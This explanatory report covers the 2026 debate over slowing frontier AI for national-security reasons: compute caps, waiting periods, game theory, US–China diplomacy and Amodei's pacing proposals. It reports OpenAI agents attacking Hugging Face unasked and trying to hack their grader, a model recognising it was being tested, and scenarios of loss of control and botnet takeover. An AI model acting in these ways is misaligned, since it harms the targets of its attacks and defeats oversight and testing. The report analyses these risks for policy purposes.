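# National security and calls to slow frontier AI development

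## What slowing frontier AI means and how it became a security question

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, together with the work of building its successors. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the speed of that work. In the second half of 2026, heads of leading American AI companies, some of their employees, and members of Congress called for a slowdown, mainly because they feared that AI systems were gaining abilities faster than people were learning to control them. For governments this was immediately a matter of national security, because the United States and China both treat AI as a source of national power, and a state that slows its own laboratories has to consider what its rival will do in the meantime.

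### How companies build a frontier model

Training a model begins with pretraining, in which the model acquires its basic capabilities from a very large body of data. This takes a great deal of computing power (compute), most of it from specialised chips in data centres. In the next stage, post-training, the developer refines how the model performs particular tasks. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), this stage depends less on raw compute and more on good data. Deployment means putting the trained model to use. A company deploys a model publicly when it sells access to customers, and internally when its own staff use it. Internal deployment can start first.

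The most important internal use here is research on the next model. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes ordinary assistance from the full version, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. The industry is somewhere between the two. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a claim by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. This is OpenAI's own figure, and it measures effort rather than discoveries.

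Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced models, wrote in a letter that AI self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee on 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute believes that AI capabilities could outrun human oversight on the present course, though it says it is highly uncertain. In the extreme case, known as loss of control, AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot stop them or undo what they have done.

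In most writing, superintelligence means AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, and the White House said in September that President Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). An American official who refers to SI may therefore mean any AI, including an ordinary chatbot.

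### The forms a slowdown can take

Rodriguez points out that companies could stop building stronger models tomorrow without switching off existing products, which people would go on using as before. Proposals to slow frontier AI differ in what they hold back. One important difference is whether they would slow the growth of capability itself or only the public's access to new models.

A cap on research compute limits the computing power a company may use to develop new models. A government could, for example, limit the compute for any single training run and raise the limit slowly over the years. This slows the growth of capability, but only loosely. Rodriguez compares it to rationing a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine, and notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in early 2025 that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly with a fraction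 of the compute.

Waiting periods slow the feedback loop in which each model helps develop the next. Under the law Amodei has in mind, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Such a rule need not delay the model's release to customers. It would slow capability progress more in laboratories where AI does more of the research, and hardly at all where humans still do nearly everything.

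Delayed release, by contrast, slows only public access. A laboratory finishes a model and holds it for six months of safety tests before selling it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count this as pacing, the usual word for running development below its maximum speed, because capabilities keep growing at the same rate inside the company. Unless a waiting period also applies, the company's researchers can spend those six months using the unreleased model to build a better one.

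Capability thresholds leave development unrestricted until a model can do something dangerous. For example, if a model could find unknown security flaws in software that billions of people use, its developer would have to prove that it can keep the model under control before making it more capable. This slows progress only when the proof takes a long time. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes setting such thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Amodei also prefers thresholds to compute caps.

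Thresholds are hard to verify. Rodriguez reports that testers found OpenAI's flagship model, Astra, could detect around half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in those tests is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Thresholds also tend to apply late, because a model that reaches one already exists and can be stolen.

A halt stops the training of more capable models for a fixed time or until agreed conditions are met. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that the bill would also permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities. The pause would temporarily stop all growth in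 frontier capabilities, while the ban would apply only above a set level of capability. The ban therefore requires someone to be able to recognise that level before a developer crosses it.

### Why each side can refuse a limit that both would prefer

International relations theorists call it a security dilemma when one state builds up its defences and another feels less safe as a result and arms in response. Both can end up worse off even if neither wants a fight. Frontier AI lends itself to this dilemma because the same model can serve defence and attack. A model that finds vulnerabilities in a country's own networks so that engineers can fix them can also find vulnerabilities in a rival's, and the rival cannot tell from outside which use the owner intends.

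The dispute over chips in November 2026 fits the pattern. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports that people in Washington want stricter export controls, which limit sales of chips and computing services to a rival, so that the United States gets further ahead and can slow down more comfortably. That month the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. So a step that could make it safer for the United States to slow down also gave China a grievance. It is also unclear where such steps would end, since nobody Qian asked could say how large a lead would be enough.

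The prisoner's dilemma from game theory shows why a state can refuse a limit that it would like both sides to keep. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state values the outcome at 4 if both sides keep the limit, 2 if both race, 1 if it keeps the limit while its rival races, and 5 if it races while its rival keeps the limit. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does (5 against 4, or 2 against 1). The rival reasons the same way, so both race and end up with 2, although both would have preferred 4.

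If racing alone is worth only 3, the state would rather keep the limit, provided the rival keeps it too. Its choice then depends on the probability *p* that the rival complies. Keeping the limit is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice only if *p* exceeds one half. If a cheating rival could gain a decisive advantage, and the value of keeping the limit alone fell from 1 to −3 as a result, *p* would have to exceed five sixths. A government may therefore sincerely want the limit and still refuse it because it isn't confident enough that the rival will comply.

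Much of the dispute is about which of these two situations the United States and China are in. People put a high value on racing alone if they think the winner takes everything, and a low value if they think the winner may lose control of what it has built.

Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. Rodriguez argues that each week a company holds back, its rivals can win over customers, investors and researchers, so none wants to go first. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Recursive self-improvement would make pausing a greater disadvantage. A company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind, but it might fall several months behind a competitor whose AI did all of its research. A government can solve this problem by binding every company under its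 jurisdiction at once. No authority can bind both the United States and China, which is why talk of a limit between them turns so quickly to verification, or how each party checks that the other complies.

It also matters whether a person objects to any slowdown or only to a unilateral one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and the first reason he gives is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason against a pause that China does not join, and wants Amodei to say whether he would welcome an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Amodei's other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, would also count against a joint pause.

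### The events of 2026

In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Other companies, including Anthropic, had less severe incidents. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, argues for slowing down because of the attack and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. The essay links to a letter about pacing from employees of AI companies.

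Within two days, Trump rejected a slowdown, telling reporters at his Doonbeg resort that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), he sees leadership in AI as a contest with China and wants as little regulation as possible. Later that month he hosted Xi in Washington, where the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents. He and the heads of six technology companies also signed an accord that provides for auditors but is voluntary.

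Presidents Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. The reported results of the year's meetings cover communication and cooperation on AI risks but include no limit on the speed of development. They expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

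On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, with principles for a federal law, and said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI followed within hours with its own call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Officials and the signatories of the September accord met on 3 December and set two deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to hire external auditors by the end of December and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. In the same week, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier development. Democrats, who take control of Congress in the new year, want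 binding safeguards, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports no consensus on which ones.

### Five positions and five questions

The Trump administration wants to keep the American lead in AI and sees limits on development as a threat to it. The lead is the number of months by which the best American models precede equally capable ones from another country. Amodei would slow down for the sake of safety, but by less than the full lead. Campaigners and some researchers think this is not enough and call for an international halt. Some strategists instead favor deterrence, in which states would threaten to disable any AI project that came close to giving its owner a decisive advantage. China, Britain and some other governments speak of common safety rules and human control. China also opposes American chip restrictions.

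These positions differ on five questions. How much of its lead would the United States lose by slowing down? Could a large enough lead in AI undermine nuclear deterrence, which rests on each side's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack? How should a state weigh the danger of losing control of AI against the danger of falling behind? Can anyone verify compliance with a limit well enough to catch a violator before it pulls ahead? And on what terms, if any, could a government accept a limit without giving up its strategic position?

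## The case for keeping the American lead

The Trump administration opposes a slowdown because it expects AI to become a main source of economic and military power and wants the United States to stay ahead. The White House set out this policy in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*, which describes a race for global dominance in AI. In the foreword, which Computer Weekly quotes, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative.

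### The government's argument

In the introduction to its AI Action Plan, the US government predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits (reprinted with commentary in CNAS's *Noteworthy*, 2025). It therefore wants other countries to adopt American chips and models, and hopes to form a lasting alliance with those that do.

On this view, regulation is a handicap in the race. The *2025 AI Action Plan*, as reproduced by AGORA (2025), directs federal agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding money. It allows for "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. A cap on training compute would be hard to fit under that exception, because such a cap is meant to slow development.

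Trump has applied the same reasoning to international rules. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. He called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management. Interfax-Ukraine reports that he gave as his reason that he did not want to destroy its enormous potential. He accepts some international agreements on AI. Four days earlier, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, had signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and securing supply chains.

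Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also argues that coming second would be dangerous. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei agreeing with him that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Amodei fears that Chinese projects would take safety risks that American companies avoid, and that they could dominate democracies militarily even if nothing went wrong. So people who want a slowdown can share the administration's fear of a Chinese lead.

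In prisoner's dilemma terms, the administration sees being the only side to keep a limit as a very bad outcome, because the United States might then face a stronger rival and be unable to catch up. It would therefore need to be nearly certain that China would comply before accepting a limit.

### How a better model would become national power

An AI model adds to a country's security only when it is used. The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Department of Defense, set out its plans for using AI in a memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January. In it, Hegseth orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" and calls for suppliers to make their latest models available to the military within 30 days of public release. He also accepts that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system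 to act as its developers intend, but Hegseth does not define the word and may only mean agreement among offices.

Cyber operations are the fastest way to turn a better model into usable power. A model that finds an unknown flaw in widely used software can also write the code to exploit it, and its owner can run thousands of copies without building a factory. Defenders can use a similar model to find the flaw first, but they are safe only once they have installed the fix. Even a lead of a few months could matter. The July attack on Hugging Face is evidence that AI agents can already carry out such operations against a real company. But it also complicates the case for keeping the lead, because nobody had asked the agents to attack, and a state needs a cyber weapon that hits only the targets it chooses.

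Intelligence agencies collect more images, messages and sensor readings than their analysts can study. A model can sort this material, and a better one should miss less and raise fewer false alarms if it can access the data. The January memo therefore gives military departments 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data, and requires any office that refuses a request from the department's AI chief to justify the refusal within seven days. In July the department awarded an $821 million task order to integrate data and tools on its War Data Platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, though the award does not show whether intelligence has improved.

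In military planning, AI would mainly save time. A commander whose staff can compare more options in an hour may be able to act before the enemy reacts. One of the memo's seven priority projects, Agent Network, would use AI agents in everything from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Another would improve the simulations in which forces rehearse against opponents that use AI. The department has also offered general-purpose models to some three million staff through a portal called GenAI.mil. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender* reports that the portal began with Google's Gemini in December 2025 and has since added versions of Grok and ChatGPT. Measuring whether these models improve decisions is much harder than counting the staff who have access to them.

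A good AI model can help a drone navigate when the enemy jams its radio link, and can let one operator direct many drones, but someone still has to manufacture the drones in large numbers. In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", or using cheap weapons to defeat expensive ones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders want to nominate a commander by 7 January and reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command also needs authorisation from Congress, so for now the announcement is evidence of what the Pentagon intends.

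AI could speed up weapons research by proposing designs and testing them in simulation before anyone builds a prototype. The memo's Open Arsenal project is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The Action Plan is more cautious about science in general, and warns that AI's predictions are of little use unless scientists can also run more experiments. The Navy, which is very early in developing its SSN(X) attack submarine, has asked for ideas on using AI to lay out the systems inside it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

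Economic strength adds to national security more slowly. If AI raises productivity, the country has more income to tax and more industry to draw on in a war, and foreign customers come to depend on its products. At APEC, Trump claimed that investment in new equipment had risen by 21 per cent in 2026 and that exports were at a record. But he credited tax cuts, deregulation and trade agreements, so these figures do not establish how much AI contributed, let alone how much of the gain depends on having the best model.

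### Aschenbrenner's stronger claim

Even if all these gains are real, a rival could still be able to defend itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went much further in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, arguing that superintelligence (in the usual sense, not the administration's) would give its owner complete dominance over states without it.

He argues that a state with superintelligence would have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, all more capable than the best humans and working day and night. They could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robots would then automate physical labour, so the leader could also outproduce its rivals, and its economy might grow by tens of per cent a year.

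Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can mean in battle. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead by his figures. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a nuclear-armed state, and that a few months might suffice if AI development were accelerating fast enough.

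The analogy shows that a gap of decades in deployed weapons can decide a war, but not that a lead of a year or two in AI would produce such a gap. For that, Aschenbrenner relies on his forecast of automated research. He acknowledges unknown limits and frictions, but thinks the number of AI scientists would overcome them. The most obvious frictions are experiments, factories and field trials, where the Action Plan also expects problems.

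Aschenbrenner also distrusts treaties. He argues that once both governments took superintelligence seriously, they would see that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. Each would then be tempted to attempt a breakout, abandoning the agreed limits and advancing before the other could respond. He contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left each superpower with so many thousands of warheads that cheating by building a few more could not have overturned the balance. If a small lead in AI is decisive, no AI agreement would have a comparable margin of safety.

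The administration leaves out his plan for using the lead. He expected that a careful country might have to slow down at critical moments, perhaps by six months in the middle of the acceleration, to make sure it could control its systems. This would be possible with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one. His argument therefore supports getting ahead partly to slow down later, which puts him closer to Amodei than to a government that rejects a slowdown at any point.

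Events since 2024 have borne out some of Aschenbrenner's expectations. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, and the American military now talks about AI as a race. In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, and its head, Cameron Stanley, promised "decisive military superiority across every domain", but the office kept its existing programmes. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on automated research leading to weapons that leave a rival defenceless, which is still a forecast.

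He also wanted laboratories to work closely with the military. Anthropic did so only within limits, as Savage Minds recounts. The company barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and removed its products from national security systems. So the government was willing to give up some of the best American models over the terms of their use, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the military must always have the latest ones.

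### What the administration accepts instead

The administration prefers checking how companies handle their models to limiting how quickly they build them. On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, particularly for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks, and to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that these controls work, and an independent board committee receives their reports.

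These promises don't limit what a model can do or require a waiting period before the next one. If an auditor finds a fault, the company promises to fix it but has no stated duty to stop training in the meantime. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, so two companies could pass very different inspections.

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His AI adviser David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, which Basu read as a declaration of mission accomplished. Amodei called the accord only "a start". According to its text, it may later make sense to turn these steps into law. That would make the audits compulsory, and Trump could accept it without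 agreeing to any slowdown.

Google, Microsoft and xAI have separately agreed to let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Through such tests, the government could learn of a dangerous capability before the public or a rival had access to it. The tests might delay a release, but the company could continue its internal research.

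Trump has also formed a Super Intelligence Force, whose stated job is to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. ExecutiveGov lists among its members the Pentagon's research chief, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the federal personnel office. The force's stated job does not include a regulator's power to stop a training run.

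### What a lead is for

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that "leading in AI" can mean many things. America might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China runs AI in more of its factories and vehicles. He asks whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, can defeat the other side's countermeasures, and will survive the next model release. Drones also need minerals, components, energy and trained units, which a better model does not supply by itself.

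The government's Action Plan names slow adoption, rather than a shortage of models, as the main obstacle to using AI's potential. The Pentagon memo measures its projects by how quickly they reach users. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, a few months' delay in training new models would do the armed forces little harm at first, because they are not yet making full use of existing models.

Supporters of the lead can reply that frontier models are general-purpose. A government does not know which ability will matter in the next crisis, so it is safer to be ahead in the technology that improves all of them. This argument is strongest for cyber operations, where a new model could be useful within days and older models might be unable to counter it. It is much weaker for submarines and drone fleets, where progress is limited by how fast they can be built.

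Supporters of keeping the American lead find it harder to say how large it should be. Aschenbrenner gives a figure of about two years, but the administration's goal of "unchallenged" dominance sets no point at which the United States would be far enough ahead to slow down. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that such a goal could itself provoke a conflict. If Beijing believed, even wrongly, that American companies were about to gain a decisive advantage, it might attack their data centres or move against Taiwan, which makes their most advanced chips.

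Aschenbrenner also sees this danger, and he proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits, and China would accept rules on safety and proliferation. He expects China to agree because it would have no better option. The Cairo Review argues that people who count on a rival taking such a bargain misjudge how great powers behave. Aschenbrenner's plan works only if Chinese leaders, while they still have time to act, would rather trust an American promise than try to stop the American project.

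## The case for slowing down by less than the lead

Amodei shares the administration's fear of a Chinese lead, but he argues that a country that is ahead can develop AI more slowly and carefully as long as it stays ahead. In his September essay, which Qian quotes, Amodei writes that the lead over authoritarian states limits how much democracies can slow down, and that if American companies slow "by more than this amount", Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them.

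### What the extra time is for

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when people were already proposing one, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them for signs of danger would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can act coherently and deceive people, and researchers can learn from their failures. He believes that if companies spent even an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

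According to The Indian Express, he would have companies run their operations more carefully, bring models closer to human values, test them for longer, and improve interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

He thinks the need is urgent because of the July attack on Hugging Face. He fears that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm of more capable but no better aligned agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He is extrapolating from an incident that he acknowledges hurt nobody and cost little, and his forecast depends on capabilities continuing to grow as fast as he expects.

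### How much slowing the lead allows

Suppose American companies are *L* months ahead and work at a fraction *r* of their full speed, while Chinese companies carry on as before. The lead shrinks by 1 − *r* months every month and lasts for *L*/(1 − *r*) months. With a hypothetical lead of eight months, the Americans could work at half speed for 16 months before China drew level. By then they would have made eight months' progress instead of 16, a delay equal to their original lead. They could spread the delay over a longer or shorter period, but they couldn't make it larger than the lead without falling behind.

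Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, puts the American lead at several months or more but calls such estimates uncertain. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it acted now. The current lead would probably not cover the year or two that Amodei wants for alignment, while a lead of 12 to 24 months would roughly cover it, with little left over. His plan therefore needs either a longer lead or a slowdown that includes China.

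The calculation assumes that China's speed does not depend on America's. ChinaTalk disputes this, arguing that a slowdown would shrink the lead by less than many people think, partly because Chinese laboratories would have fewer new American models to learn from.

### The three steps of September 2026

Amodei's first step is to place outside evaluators inside every frontier company. He suggests they could come from organisations such as METR, which tests AI systems. The evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and mostly the same permissions as the company's own risk assessors. They would report incidents and check whether the company follows its stated safety practices. They would also examine how the company trains its models, because a finished model may behave better when it recognises a test.

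Amodei compares evaluators placed inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. He also expects the evaluators to make the other steps easier to check, since a company that had promised to delay a training run would find it hard to start one with them in the building. He committed Anthropic to this step immediately and asked governments to require it of the other frontier companies.

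In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. He wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily while legislators work on a law. A slowdown at this stage would bind American companies but not Chinese ones, so his rule about the lead applies here.

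An article from the Toda Peace Institute objects to relying on a coalition of democracies, arguing that governance has to extend further if the risks are as large as Amodei says. It proposes a United Nations process on verification, and it would give the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting test standards.

The third step is to seek agreements with authoritarian governments. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes several levels of ambition, starting with bans on certain dangerous uses, such as AI assistance with biological weapons. Governments could then require tests for acute risks before release, set up a global standards body, and perhaps agree on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement. Amodei considers a broad agreement to slow all AI development much harder, because the reward for cheating could be enormous. He would accept a deal only if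 the parties could verify it well, or if it were so narrow that a violation would not give the violator an existential military advantage. In prisoner's dilemma terms, a narrow deal limits what a government loses if its rival cheats, so the government needs less trust in the rival to sign.

Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the leaders of competing companies expressed support, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks, and promised to let independent evaluators in. According to Kumari, Altman named two main dangers: that humans lose control of AI, and that one person or company gains too much power through it. But the promises covered only the first step, which need not slow anything down. Alberto doubts that a slowdown will happen, because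 neither Trump nor Xi has accepted the proposal.

### The five principles of November 2026

In his second essay Amodei outlined a federal law based on five principles:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. They would have to submit to testing and auditing.
3. They would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law would pace the frontier itself.

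The proposed speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model in its own research. It would delay companies' progress by less than the full waiting period, because their researchers could keep using the previous model.

Amodei wants the law to set a minimum. Zvi quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm if it fails to take reasonable care. Zvi agrees with both points but doubts that the first three principles have enough force. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law without revealing much. He says that Anthropic already keeps one framework for California's AI safety law, SB 53, and another for its own use. He adds that the labs have let evaluators in but haven't given them an employee's full access, because the labs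 also have trade secrets to protect.

Anthropic has also taken voluntary steps. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and that the wait could grow over time. The current wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants Congress to impose. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model is a larger sacrifice, though the company can continue its other research meanwhile.

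Anthropic bears most of the burden of these measures, since other American companies can continue at full speed and keep the national lead where it is. The measures therefore do little to slow the field. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, an earlier report for this reason proposed a pause only if frontier laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify the pause.

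### Preparing to slow down without doing so yet

In July 2026, before Amodei called for pacing, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking governments to pace frontier development. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, examined their claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Fist, Khan and colleagues find evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They are less sure how much such automation would speed up AI capabilities or whether it would create severe risks, and they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides.

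They would therefore have the government specify in advance the thresholds at which automated research is likely to become severely dangerous. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources away from its riskiest research and towards making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. No company would have to slow down if none crossed a threshold. Amodei's waiting period, by contrast, would apply to every much more capable model, even one that had shown no dangerous ability.

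Any preparation should also be worth having even if the danger never appears. Fist and colleagues want measures that target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, without holding back the use of existing AI or putting cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage. They also want to avoid creating a regulator that someone could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies. They fear that without preparation, a public backlash could lead to badly designed measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

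Many of their recommendations concern information. They ask companies to publish how far they have automated their research, but would not compel them to disclose the science behind it. They want the law to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research and to report incidents, and to protect whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in July, includes some of these measures. It would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving a model used only by the company's own staff.

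The plan works only if the government notices in time that a company has crossed a threshold. Fist and colleagues warn that automated research could accelerate progress "with little warning", and that much of the best evidence is inside the companies. If a company could go from using AI as an ordinary research assistant to fully automating its research in a few months, the government might act too late even with a well-chosen threshold. Amodei's waiting period avoids some of this danger because it does not depend on anyone recognising the critical moment, but it causes delay even if that moment never comes.

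### Why this camp also wants tighter chip controls

Supporters of pacing often want to slow down at home while making it harder for China to catch up. In his September essay Amodei asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centres. He also wants to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. In November he backed three bills on chips, known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The Institute for Progress wants to extend the American lead to gain time for managing risks and to strengthen the American position in negotiations.

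Under the lead rule, every month that export controls add to the lead is another month by which American companies could slow down. Amodei calls this "breathing room". Anthropic's May paper concentrates on chips because the company considers them China's main weakness. The paper cites a forecast that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also includes an estimate that, with stricter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

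Anthropic adds that a close race is itself dangerous. With a competitor just behind, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also claims that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8 per cent for American models. However, these figures measure protection against misuse and provide little evidence about loss of control, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company.

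The paper contrasts two versions of 2028. In one, Washington has tightened the controls and stopped distillation, democracies have a commanding lead and set the rules for AI, and China is more willing to talk about safety. In the other, Washington has failed to act, China has caught up or moved ahead, and authoritarian governments use the best models for repression. Anthropic wrote these scenarios to support a policy, and they leave out an obvious third possibility, in which tighter controls preserve the lead but make China unwilling to cooperate.

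That possibility is the main objection to combining the two policies. China's commerce ministry responded to the September essay by accusing Amodei of Cold War thinking (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, thinks it is unrealistic to call China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. He cites a study that found negative portrayals of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, though he notes that it did not examine political leaders. He would rather stress what both countries stand to lose, as in the Cold War talks on limiting nuclear weapons.

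Some Chinese researchers seem resentful too. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who compared letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI to letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. Readers in China's online technology communities overwhelmingly supported the post. One post and its comments cannot show what most Chinese researchers believe. But any agreement on testing models would need these researchers' help, and they have more contact with American researchers than almost anyone else in China.

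Anthropic answers that China has more reason to negotiate when it is clearly behind. Amodei expects that widening the lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to agree on limits later. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September offers some support, because it shows that the two governments can cooperate on AI while the United States restricts chips. But a communication channel requires much less of either side than a limit on development. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, did not want to wait, and before the September talks it urged both governments to begin discussing directly how to moderate the speed of AI development.

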